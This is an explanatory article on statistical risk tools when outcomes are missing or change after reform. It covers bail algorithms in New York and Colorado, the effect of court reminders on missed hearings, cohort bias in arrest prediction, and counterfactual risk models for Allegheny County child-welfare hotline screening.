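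The later article also reports that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's prior record. As a result, they ranked too many people arrested for felonies near the top of their implicit list for detention, and too many people arrested for misdemeanours near the bottom. Black and Hispanic defendants, who accounted for nearly 90% of jail spells, would gain most from a large cut in detention.

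Contraction alone is not enough for a citywide simulation, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to impute those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They also checked the algorithm on the lenient judges' cases, which did not require imputation. The two headline figures depend on the imputed outcomes, so they are less certain than the narrower finding that the algorithm identifies risky people among those whom lenient judges release.

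The simulation also assumes that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations. Real judges can ignore them, and a large randomised trial that gave judges scores from another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, found little effect on detention. That trial does not contradict the simulation, which is about how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. But a city that let judges decide how to use the algorithm should not expect 41.9% fewer people in jail.

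### What judges might have known or wanted

The judges may have had information the algorithm lacked. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this possibility using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If judges were using private information well, stricter judges would have chosen which additional people to jail at least as well as the algorithm did, by picking those who were going to miss court. Even after allowing for private information, the researchers found potentially large gains from using the algorithm. Their evidence is convincing for people whom a strict judge would jail and a lenient judge would release. It is weaker for people whom even lenient judges jail, because a judge may have seen something alarming in those cases, and nobody could observe what would have happened if those people had been released.

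Another possibility is that judges had other aims. A judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job. An algorithm that predicts only failure to appear could then look better because it ignores those other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. They reported that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulations, and that the court could have these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These checks cover only the aims they could measure, which leaves out concerns such as a judge's worry about a defendant's children.

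A report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addresses both objections by applying a test devised by the economist Ashesh Rambachan to the same New York data. The test checks whether accurate predictions could explain judges' choices, even if judges have private information and their own preferences.

Suppose a judge releases people whose risk of missing court is below some tolerance, however high or low, and jails people above it, using whatever she notices in the courtroom to estimate the risk. If she estimates risk correctly, then within any group of defendants, the people she releases have an average risk no higher than her tolerance, and the people she jails have an average risk no lower. Now suppose 40% of the people she releases from one group miss court, while lenient judges' records show that at most 30% of the people she jails from another group would have done so. Her tolerance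 would have to be at least 40% and at most 30%, which is impossible, so she must be misjudging somebody's risk. This argument assumes that she applies the same tolerance to both groups, so someone who defends her choices can still claim that she had a reason to treat them differently.

Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and found that the choices of at least 32% of New York judges failed this kind of test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a lower bound on the share of judges who make systematic mistakes, because the others may be making errors that the test can't distinguish from unusual preferences.

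### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction compares an algorithm with judges, but it can't measure how risky the whole population of defendants is, which an analyst needs to know to measure discrimination. Arnold and colleagues asked whether an algorithm recommends release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Checking only the defendants whom judges released can give the wrong answer, because judges may have screened the two groups differently.

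Their solution starts with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone assigned to her. If assignment is as good as random, the misconduct rate among her defendants is the rate for the whole population. No such judge exists in the New York data, so they estimate her rate from the trend across real judges.

In the contraction example, the stricter judge releases 70% of defendants, and 15% of those released miss court. The lenient judge releases 90%, and 18% of those released miss court. A straight line through those points reaches 19.5% at a release rate of 100%, which implies that 33 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court. The worst-case bounds for the lenient judge run from 16.2% to 26.2%, so the line replaces a range of ten percentage points with one number. A real analysis uses many judges and can fit a curve, but extending it beyond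 the most lenient judge's release rate is still extrapolation. If the people whom every judge jails are far more likely to miss court than the trend suggests, the true figure is higher.

For each race, Arnold and colleagues need two such quantities: μ, the share who would commit misconduct if released, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and ρ, the share who both would commit misconduct if released and are recommended for release by the algorithm. The algorithm's release rate is ρ/μ among people who would commit misconduct and (r − ρ)/(1 − μ) among everyone else, where r is the share of all defendants it recommends releasing. The analyst compares these rates between white and Black defendants and averages the two gaps, weighting each by how common that kind of defendant is. This doesn't require knowing what any particular jailed person would have done.

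They built a machine-learning algorithm without race or ethnicity in its training data and set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's average. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points (11%) more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap made up 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations. The gap came mainly from people who would commit misconduct if released, and it grew when the algorithm was set to release more defendants. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk tool, showed a similar gap.

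This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities, because the two studies measure different things. Moving from judges to an algorithm can leave fewer Black defendants in jail even if the algorithm is more lenient towards white defendants who pose the same risk.

### Bounds on new release policies

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) report a range instead of extrapolating. They use summary statistics on New York bail judges from an earlier study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull to examine what would happen if judges released more people.

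The first policy is to release everybody. Each judge's cases give worst-case bounds on the misconduct rate of the whole population. Since the assignment of cases to judges is as good as random, all the judges' bounds apply to the same population, and the true rate must lie within every one of them. In the example, the stricter judge's bounds are 10.5% to 40.5% and the lenient judge's are 16.2% to 26.2%. The lenient judge's range falls entirely inside the stricter judge's, so the combined bounds are 16.2% to 26.2%.

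On the New York data, the bounds are tight enough to be useful. They suggest that detained defendants would have higher misconduct rates if released than the defendants judges already release, as one would hope if judges are detaining the riskier people. The confidence interval for the racial disparity in judges' own decisions excludes zero, so the main conclusion about judges holds without extrapolation, which had given a somewhat narrower range of estimates for that disparity.

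The second policy is a quota under which the least lenient 90% of judges raise their release rates to match the top 10%. The bounds on the misconduct rate among the additional people released run from 0% to 100%, so they are useless. A judge told to release 900 people out of 1,000 need not choose the same 900 as a lenient colleague. She might instead release defendants whom no judge has ever released, and there are no outcomes for them.

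To draw useful conclusions from the data, Kolesár and colleagues have to assume a limit on how often judges disagree. Older methods often assume that judges never disagree about the ranking, so that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus others. Statistical tests frequently reject this assumption. Kolesár and colleagues allow some disagreement and take the amount from panels of judges in São Paulo who ruled on the same cases. This makes the bounds on the quota informative, provided New York bail judges disagree about as much as the São Paulo judges do, which is a big assumption but one that readers can see and dispute.

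How a court carries out a policy therefore affects how well anyone can predict its results. In a second application, to prosecutors in Massachusetts, Kolesár and colleagues find that moving cases to the most lenient prosecutors would probably reduce later crime. They can estimate this directly because those prosecutors have already handled comparable cases. If the other prosecutors kept their cases but had to match the lenient ones' rate of dropping them, the same conclusion would require much stronger assumptions.

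Missing outcomes also complicate the choice between algorithms. Regulators may want to know whether a court could replace its algorithm with one that is just as accurate and less discriminatory. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier of algorithms whose accuracy for one group can't be improved without reducing accuracy for the other group or widening the gap between them. When outcomes are missing, both this frontier and the accuracy of the court's algorithm for each group are uncertain.

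They show that an analyst can sometimes rule out an algorithm without knowing how the people in jail would have behaved if released. This works when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means similar detention rates in both groups. Detention rates don't depend on how anyone would have behaved, so fairness can be measured without the missing outcomes. If the existing algorithm is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, their method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. If they also assume ignorability and overlap, they can estimate the whole frontier. The work is so far purely theoretical, and they are still developing software and applications.

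### Filling in the missing outcomes

A developer training a model must either fill in the missing outcomes or leave those cases out. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of doing this on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. The Pennsylvania records do list an outcome for people who stayed in jail, but it is nearly always "appeared", because guards brought them to court. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, usually because they had escaped or died.

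| Method | Treatment of jailed defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | Keep "appeared" | They would have come to court if released |
| Detention as failure | Change all to "failed to appear" | None would have come |
| Released only | Leave them out | Judges' choices were unrelated to risk |
| Released, reweighted | Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | Ignorability and overlap |
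| Nearest neighbours | Impute an outcome from the 52 most similar released cases | People with similar records behave alike |

The first method repeats the asthma mistake, because a model trained on those labels rates the defendants whom judges trusted least as very reliable. The second makes the opposite mistake by assuming that every judge who jailed someone was right, so a court that used such a model would keep confirming its own past decisions. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the two could still serve as lower and upper limits in a sensitivity check, like the 10.5% and 40.5% in the first example.

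They trained three kinds of model with each method. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model, although developers usually spend far more effort on the model. Accuracy on released defendants was almost no help in choosing a method, because all fifteen combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. On the remaining cases, the first method scored highest with every kind of model, but only because the test used the same misleading labels as the training.

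Reweighting gave almost the same results as leaving the jailed defendants out. The released cases may have been representative, or the recorded features may explain too little of the judges' decisions for the weights to correct anything. The second explanation is at least as likely, because Pennsylvania judges see bail reports with much more information than the dataset contains.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that reweighting fails for any kind of defendant whom judges always jail, even when the data include everything the judge saw. The paper proposes filling in outcomes where experts consistently agree, on the grounds that their agreement is informative. This is a more cautious version of treating detention as failure. But judges can all make the same mistake, and the New York study suggests that they did so about the severity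 of the current charge.

Which outcomes are missing depends on how a developer classifies defendants who are granted bail but cannot pay it. They make up about a third of the American pretrial jail population. Steging and Zbiegień count them as jailed, because being in jail determined whether they came to court. A developer who went by the judge's order would count them as released, and would add many near-certain appearances to the training data.

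### Behaviour after release

All of these methods rely on recorded behaviour and assume that a new release policy would not change it. Contraction assumes that the 700 people left in the example would have missed the same 77 court dates if the court had adopted the algorithm. Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases everyone, and assume that people would behave as they did before. Kolesár and colleagues explicitly assume that a quota affects outcomes only by changing who gets released. They note that this assumption fails if releasing more people weakens deterrence and so increases crime directly.

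The estimates can also be too high. If a court starts sending reminders before hearings, the same defendants will miss fewer dates than the older records predict. A growing number of American states are ending cash bail, too. Some of the New Yorkers in the 2008–2013 data stood to lose money if they missed court, so even a perfect estimate of their behavior may not apply to defendants released without bail.

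## Pretrial reform in Colorado: old risk estimates under new rules

Bail reforms such as court reminders change how released defendants behave, and so change Y(0), the outcome if a defendant is released. A risk tool can therefore be out of date on the first day of a reform, even if its developers knew how everyone in jail would have behaved if released under the old rules.

Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, use the term "zombie predictions" for risk estimates about new defendants that are based on outcomes from a bail system now being reformed. They expect the errors to be mostly overestimates, because legislators adopt reforms partly to lower the risks of release, and the tools are trained on older records. Judges may then jail or closely supervise people who only needed a reminder of their court date.

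Limiting money bail could also lower the risk of a new arrest. Many defendants spend days or weeks in jail before they can pay, and research suggests that this makes them more likely to be arrested again. Koepke and Robinson cite a study of defendants in Harris County, Texas, who were given the lowest bail, $500, between 2008 and 2013. The study estimated that releasing them immediately would have freed 40,000 more people before trial and prevented 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanours. A tool trained on people who were jailed first would overestimate the risk of people who were released immediately.

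### Projected and recorded rates

The main example is the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool. Its developers sampled 2,000 people booked into jail in ten counties but used only 1,315 of them to build the model, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The tool scores each defendant on 12 items, such as 13 points for a pending case and 5 for having no phone, and uses the total, up to 82 points, to assign one of four risk categories. The developers released a revised version in October 2012, and Colorado's bail reform became law in May 2013.

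Koepke and Robinson compare the developers' projections with later results in Denver and Mesa counties.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed court** | | | | |
| Projected | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
| Denver 2013 | 7% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| Denver 2014 | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Mesa 2014 | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| **New offence** | | | | |
| Projected | 9% | 20% | 31% | 42% |
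| Denver 2013 | 3% | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| Denver 2014 | 4% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Mesa 2014 | 11% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

In the highest category, people missed court less than half as often as the developers had projected. The gaps are smaller for the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation built from nearly 750,000 cases in more than 300 jurisdictions. In its highest category for missed court dates, the projected rate was 40%, and the rate in places that later tested the tool was 30%. In the highest category for new criminal activity, the projected rate was 55% and the recorded rate was 52%. In the fourth of the six categories for new criminal activity, the recorded rate was 34%, higher than the projected 30%.

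### Explanations other than the reform

These comparisons are not experiments. The Colorado projections pool data from ten counties, and Koepke and Robinson give no pre-reform rates for Denver or Mesa, so the gap could have existed before the reform.

Denver's mix of defendants suggests that something was different even before the reform. The developers expected 31% of defendants to fall into the top two risk categories, but in Denver the share was 49% in 2012, before the reform, and 51% in 2013. Koepke and Robinson say that the cause is unclear. A law passed in 2013 can't have caused the high share in 2012. Zombie predictions wouldn't explain it either, because the tool scores people on things like their age at first arrest, their housing and their record, which a reminder programme doesn't change.

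The scoring rules may have contributed. For several items, "unknown" adds as many points as the riskiest answer. Someone who doesn't answer the questions about phone, home, housing payments, alcohol and mental health gets 26 points, enough to move from the lowest category to the second. If Denver's interviews had more blanks than the developers' data, fairly ordinary defendants would have ended up in the high categories and lowered the failure rates there. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would account for both oddities in Denver.

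The projections may also have been too extreme from the start. The developers chose their 12 items from 177 variables, and with only 1,315 people, some of the patterns they found were probably due to chance. If 8% of those people were in the top category, as projected, the 49% figure comes from about 105 defendants. A model fitted this way usually separates new people less sharply, so rates fall in the top category and hold steady or rise in the lowest. The missed-court rates fit this pattern, whereas a reform that made everyone more likely to come to court should have lowered the rate in the lowest category too.

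Changes in who was released could also affect the recorded rates, since the records contain no useful outcomes for people in jail. If Denver's judges began to hold the most worrying people in category 4, the category's rate would fall without any change in behaviour. If they released more of them, the rate would rise and could hide a real improvement.

Later records make the reform an even less convincing explanation. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) covered 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties, including Denver and Mesa. Given the mix of risk categories in these cases, the 2012 projections imply that 24% of defendants would miss court and 27% would commit a new offence. In fact 30% missed at least one court date, but only 20% received a formal sanction for it, such as a warrant. About 29% were arrested again. The old projections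 were therefore about right for new arrests, but too low for missed court dates if all of them count and too high if only those that led to a sanction do. The earlier comparison could have the same problem if the developers' definitions differed from those of Denver and Mesa.

The tool, by contrast, ranked defendants poorly. The projected rates and category sizes imply an AUC of about 0.68 for missed court dates, but Terranova and Ward found 0.54 in one comparison and 0.59 in another.

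The March 2018 draft of *Danger Ahead* says that zombie predictions "will lead to" overestimates of risk. In a later abstract, Koepke and Robinson say only that old data "may cause" such overestimates, and the Colorado figures can support no more than this weaker claim.

### Reminders and redesigned forms

The evidence that court procedures affect whether people appear is much better. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) studied people in New York City with summonses for low-level offences such as drinking in public. Normally, about 40% of them missed court. The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned arrest warrants only on the back. The new form moved the date and place to the top and put the warning on the front in bold.

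Police officers switched to the new form in 2016, mostly when they finished their old pads or a supervisor handed out new ones. The researchers compared people who received one of an officer's last old forms with people who received one of the same officer's first new ones. This regression discontinuity design assumes that the two groups were alike except for the form, and their past records and offences were similar. The new form reduced missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 47%. A model perfectly calibrated on the old forms would have kept predicting 47% for people whose risk was now about 41%.

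The researchers also ran a randomised trial of text messages with 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Without texts, 37.9% missed court. Three texts in the week before the hearing lowered that by 8 percentage points on average, and by 9.9 points when the texts combined a warning about warrants with help planning the trip. But only 11% of people gave a number, and these defendants rarely face jail or bail before trial, so texts could affect people at a bail hearing differently.

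*Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) tested text message reminders on people with more serious cases. The study randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced felony charges, to get reminders or not. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of the control group and 9.7% of the group that got reminders. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them.

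Other trials have had weaker results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier trials of texts, including the one in New York. In the largest, with 30,870 defendants, the texts cut missed court dates by 8.2 percentage points from 21%. In a trial with 10,228 defendants, missed dates fell by 2 points from 13%, which could have been due to chance. In the smallest, with 946, warrants rose by 1.8 points from 22.5%, well within the range of chance.

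The remaining trial took place in rural Shasta County, California. Among 1,096 defendants with housing, half of the control group missed court, and text reminders reduced that share by 6 percentage points, though the estimate is uncertain. J-PAL's *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court* gives the full sample as 1,459 people charged with misdemeanours, so the result excludes about a quarter of them.

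Zottola, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evidence*, describe a meta-analysis of 12 studies of court reminders sent by text, call or postcard, covering 79,255 people. People who received a reminder were about 35% less likely to miss court. A reduction of that size would lower Colorado's projected 49% to only about 32%, well above the rates in Denver and Mesa, so reminders alone are unlikely to explain the gap, even if both counties had introduced them at the time of the reform.

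Some Colorado defendants were already getting reminders before the reform. Jefferson County, one of the ten counties in the tool's sample, was phoning defendants in 2010. That year 92% of the people its caller reached came to court, compared with 73% of those she didn't reach. The comparison was not randomised, and people who answer the phone may be more likely to come to court even without a reminder.

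### Arrest rates in two generations

Risk can also change without a reform. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The researchers trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* explains that the older group grew up with high crime rates and the war on drugs, while the younger group came of age as crime fell and policing changed.

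The models were well calibrated for the older group but not for the younger one. A simple model overestimated the younger group's chance of arrest by about 89%, and one with 35 features by 56%. Younger people to whom the simple model gave a 40% risk had an actual risk of about 21% on average. The models overestimated risk in every racial group the researchers studied, and still did when the researchers added earlier arrests to the models or left out drug arrests.

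This comparison is more informative than the one in Colorado because it uses the same features and the same definition of arrest for both groups, but it still can't isolate a cause. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. The sample also covers the general population, so the effect could be larger or smaller among people already facing charges. Many of the downward trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the younger group might underestimate risk for the next one.

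### Can the ranking survive?

One reply to Koepke and Robinson is that courts mainly need to rank people by risk. If a reform halved everyone's odds of missing court, the predicted probabilities would be too high, but the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. A court that had decided to detain a fixed number of people could keep using the old scores.

Reforms help some people more than others. Suppose one defendant has a 40% risk of missing court, mostly because he forgets appointments, and another has a 30% risk because she can't get time off work. Reminders might lower his risk to 25% and hers only to 28%, which reverses their risk ranking.

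In Chicago, both models ranked people by risk less accurately in the younger group than in the older one. The simple model's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.67, while the larger model's fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. But who counts as high-risk can change a lot even when AUC changes little. Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger group itself and compared the quarter of people that each version rated riskiest. Across eight pairs of models, the average overlap was only 53%.

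Courts also often attach consequences to particular scores. New Jersey uses a grid that turns Public Safety Assessment scores into recommendations, from release without conditions to detention. If everyone's risk falls, the scores can still rank people perfectly while the grid recommends detention for people whose risk no longer justifies it.

It is less clear how often this happens. In 2017, New Jersey judges detained 18.1% of defendants, compared with the 5.1% expected under the grid, and released 7.5% without conditions, compared with the expected 26.9%. Koepke and Robinson suggest that the tool may have overestimated risk, that more people than expected may have faced serious charges, or that judges may have been stricter than the grid. They didn't have the data to separate these explanations.

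### Recalibration and the first people affected

Zottola and colleagues, who defend risk tools, argue that the tools generally predict outcomes well, and better than unaided human judgement. They advise courts to validate a tool locally before or soon after adopting it, and again every five to ten years. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* cites a check of 10,289 New Mexico cases from 2017 to 2020, in which the scores still predicted failures.

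Such studies often focus on AUC, which would not reveal that every probability was twice as high as it should be. They can also set a low standard for validity. Terranova and Ward concluded that the Colorado tool was valid because its AUC was better than chance, though they recommended improving it.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities directly. Koepke and Robinson suggest grouping released defendants by score and comparing each group's failure rates before and after a reform. Analysts often use a formula such as

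log odds of new risk = a + b · log odds of old risk,

where a moves everyone's risk up or down and b spreads the estimates out or draws them together. In Denver in 2014, the missed-court rate in category 3 was 16% instead of the projected 23%. Changing a alone to correct this would reduce category 4's estimate from 49% to 38%, still far above the recorded 23%. The analyst would have to change b as well.

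When b is positive, the formula doesn't change the ranking, so it can't fix a tool that ranks people badly. In Chicago, the weights of individual features had changed too. Having an immigrant parent or caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group, but with a higher risk in the younger group if the caregiver was a first-generation immigrant. Correcting for this requires refitting the model. Terranova and Ward did so in Colorado, dropping the questions about phones and housing and adding past missed court dates. The version they piloted had an AUC of 0.65.

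All of these repairs require outcomes from after the reform. Estimating a 20% failure rate to within about 4 points, with 95% confidence, requires outcomes for around 380 people. A county that releases ten people a month from its highest category would need more than three years to reach that number, plus the time for their cases to finish. Meanwhile, judges have to use the old estimates to decide the cases that will supply the new data. If an overestimate leads a judge to jail someone, the county can't observe how that person would have behaved on release.

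In practice the delay can be much longer. Terranova and Ward published their revised tool in July 2020, seven years after Colorado's reform. Montana and colleagues note that New York City used a tool from 2003 without updating it until 2020. In 2017, the city's Criminal Justice Agency described plans for a replacement based on data from 2009 to 2015, which predated the citywide expansion of supervised release in March 2016. Conditions can also change after an update. According to ideas42 (2025), a behavioural design organisation that promotes court reminders, Colorado increased participation in its reminder programme by 300% when it began to enrol people automatically.

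A court could adjust its risk estimates in advance using results from trials elsewhere, much as Sperrin and colleagues did with published drug effects. But the five earlier text-message trials found effects ranging from a 39% relative reduction to an 8% relative increase, so a 23% risk could be adjusted to anything from 14% to 25%. Using the average effect would probably be better than making no adjustment, provided judges knew how uncertain it was.

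Koepke and Robinson would rather have courts wait for new data before they use a tool. If courts won't wait, they would have them update the tool early and give recent cases more weight. Waiting leaves the decision to judges, whose experience also comes from the old system. Montana and colleagues point out that judges may make the same mistake as the models, and that researchers don't yet know how well people adjust their expectations as society changes. Koepke and Robinson also suggest automatically releasing everyone charged with certain misdemeanours. Judges would not need risk estimates for these defendants, and the court would learn how all of them behaved.

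## Child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania: estimating risk without intervention

A neighbour or teacher can report a family to a child welfare agency again whether or not the agency investigated the first report. Every family in the data therefore has an outcome, as every patient did in the hospital data, whereas a court can't observe whether someone in jail would have come to a hearing. But for many families, the outcome followed an investigation and any help that came with it.

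American child abuse hotlines take more than four million calls a year. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the worker who takes a call either "screens in" the report, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. After an investigation, the county may offer the family services or place the child in another home. The agency must respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger or soon will be, so the worker needs to know the risk to the child if nobody investigates. If T = 1 denotes investigation, this risk without intervention is E[Y(0) | X].

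A model trained on recorded outcomes underestimates the risk without intervention for families whom services usually help, as the pneumonia model did for asthma patients. A worker who follows its score will screen out the next such family, which then goes without the services that kept similar families from being reported to the hotline again.

### The Allegheny comparison

Coston and colleagues first ran their comparison on artificial cases, then repeated it on more than 30,000 real calls to the Allegheny hotline. Each call had over 1,000 features, including the type of allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved. The outcome to predict was another report to the hotline within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the county would place a child outside the home, but placement happens only after an investigation, so it can't be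 used to measure the risk without an investigation.

Coston and colleagues trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The first used all the calls to predict recorded outcomes. The second, which they call a counterfactual risk assessment, used only screened-out calls to estimate the risk without an investigation. They tested both models in three ways.

| Outcomes used in the test | Which model ranked families better | Calibration |
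|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Recorded-outcome model | Counterfactual model seems to overestimate risk |
| Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls | About equal | About equal |
| Estimated outcomes of all calls without investigation | Counterfactual model | Recorded-outcome model underestimates risk |

The third test is the relevant one, but its outcomes are partly estimates, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models' scores with what social workers did later. If social workers judge risk well, scores should be highest for families whose children they placed outside the home, followed by families they offered services, other investigated families and screened-out families. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The recorded-outcome model gave high scores to screened-out families more often than to any other group.

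At the time, workers screened in about half of all calls. If they had used the counterfactual model to choose that half, they would have screened in 73% of the cases that ended in placement. With the recorded-outcome model, they would have screened in just over half of those cases. For predicting placement, the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62 and the recorded-outcome model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

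This is good evidence against the recorded-outcome model and weaker evidence for the counterfactual one. An AUC of 0.62 is modest, and the model may agree with social workers partly because its features include the call workers' own ratings. Another report to the hotline is also an imperfect measure of harm, because some harm is never reported and families who deal with many public agencies have more people around them who might call.

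### Three estimates of the outcome without an investigation

In a hypothetical group of 100 families with similar records, workers investigated 80 and did not investigate the other 20. Of those 20, 8 had another report. How many of the 100 would have had another report if workers had investigated none of them?

One method is to fit an outcome model to the uninvestigated families and apply it to all 100. If 8 in 20 is typical, the estimate is 40. This assumes ignorability, overlap, and an outcome model with the right form. With over 1,000 features, hardly any two families match exactly, so the model has to rely on data from less similar families. If those families tend to be safer, it might estimate 30% for this group instead of 40%.

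As in the hospital example, the analyst can also use inverse weighting, which relies on a model of the workers' decisions instead of the outcomes. These families had a 20% chance of being left alone, so each of the 20 that were left alone counts five times, and their 8 reports become 40. This method needs the same two assumptions plus a good model of the decisions. If the analyst mistakenly estimates the chance at 50%, each family counts only twice and the estimate falls to 16. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable, because a family with a 1% chance of being left alone counts as 100 families.

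Developers can use the same weights in training so that the uninvestigated families better represent the whole caseload. Weighting the training data made no difference in Allegheny, probably because Coston and colleagues had plenty of data and used a flexible model.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model's prediction for every family and uses the weights to correct it. For each family, the analyst calculates

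φ = m(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − m(X)),

where m(X) is the outcome model's estimate of risk without an investigation and π(X) is the estimated chance of an investigation. For investigated families, T is 1 and the correction disappears.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives all 100 families a risk of 30%, or 30 reports in total. Among the 20 uninvestigated families it predicts 6 reports, but there were 8. Each of the 2 extra reports counts five times, which adds 10 and brings the estimate to 40. The table shows what happens when one or both models are wrong.

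| | Correct weight of 5 | Wrong weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model gives 40% (correct) | 40 | 40 |
| Outcome model gives 30% (wrong) | 40 | 34 |

The estimate is right if either model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, so it is often small. But the method relies on ignorability, so it can still be wrong if the data lack a feature that influenced the workers' decisions and also predicted danger.

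### Changing the test as well as the training

To test any risk model for this decision, the analyst replaces the recorded outcome with φ. Averaging φ over the families the model flags gives its precision, the share of flagged families who would have had another report without an investigation. Dividing the sum of φ over flagged families by the sum over all families gives its recall, the share of all such families that the model flags. To check calibration, the analyst compares the average φ with the average score within each band of scores.

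Testing a model only on screened-out calls can mislead, as it did with the artificial cases. Workers are more likely to screen in a report if the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and a model may rank such cases more accurately because it has more information about them. In Allegheny, the recorded-outcome model did badly on the investigated families, so the test on screened-out calls missed the problem.

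The assumptions also affect how analysts prepare the data. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where overlap is poor because workers almost always investigate, since a worker who already knows what to do doesn't need a score. They also gave every child in a family the same decision. They consider ignorability reasonable because the data contain most of what the call workers used, but they acknowledge nobody can test it.

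### Factors that the model can't use

Sometimes the county has recorded a factor that influenced workers but can't give it to the model. Suppose 200 families are identical in the data the model receives, but half were reported for serious allegations and half for mild ones. Without an investigation, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second would have another report, or 40% overall. Workers investigate 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the mild ones, which leaves 10 serious and 90 mild cases uninvestigated. Those 100 families have 6 + 18 = 24 further reports, so a model trained on them without the allegations estimates the risk without investigation as 24% instead of 40%.

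Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, explain why a child welfare agency might leave the call out of its model. Its software could not analyse speech during the call, and the agency wanted a model that people could interpret. It also wanted the score to reflect longer-term risk, separately from the immediate danger the worker heard about. Similarly, an agency may not want race in the model, but if race influenced past decisions, training without it can bias the estimates.

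Their solution is to use the extra factors in training but not in the final model. In the example, the analyst first fits a model that includes the allegations and learns the risks of 60% and 20%. The analyst then trains a second model on all 200 families to predict the first model's estimates from the county records alone. Since half of the families have serious allegations, the second model gives the correct 40%. In the doubly robust version, the second model predicts φ instead.

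They tried this on Allegheny data, with a different target: whether the county would offer services to a family if it investigated. The final models could not use race or the allegations. Error was the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 if the county offered services and 0 if it did not. The ordinary model's error was 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-stage model and 0.248 for its doubly robust version.

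The improvement is statistically clear, but a model that gave every family a 50% chance would score 0.25. The new methods seem to have removed a bias but left a model with very little predictive value for this task. The ordinary method did best in some of the simulations, where hidden factors mattered little and the analyst used random forests.

### Factors that nobody recorded

The two-stage method can't help if a caseworker learned something in conversation and never wrote it down. The right weights are then unknown, so Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) work with a range of possible weights in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*.

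The width of the range depends on a number Γ, which limits how far hidden factors could have changed the odds of going without the intervention. In the first example, families had a 20% chance of going without it, or odds of 1 to 4. If Γ is 2, a particular family's true odds could be as low as 1 to 8, which gives a weight of 9, or as high as 1 to 2, which gives a weight of 3. The method finds the risk score that performs best under the least favourable weights in this range.

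Edmonds and colleagues add restrictions to rule out combinations of weights that make no sense. The weighted families must resemble the whole population in their recorded features. The method can also assume that hidden information, on average, helped caseworkers direct resources to people at higher risk. An analyst who suspects that the hidden information was mostly prejudice can drop this assumption.

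They tested the method on 15 public datasets, none of them about child welfare, using simulated treatment decisions so that they knew everyone's untreated outcome. In one setting, the odds of being treated were about seven times as high for people heading for a bad outcome as for others with the same features. The average calibration error was 0.146 with ordinary weighting, 0.139 with a doubly robust method and 0.121 with the new one. But ordinary weighting did better when there were no hidden factors, with an error of 0.061, compared with 0.074 for the new method with a small Γ and 0.109 with a larger one.

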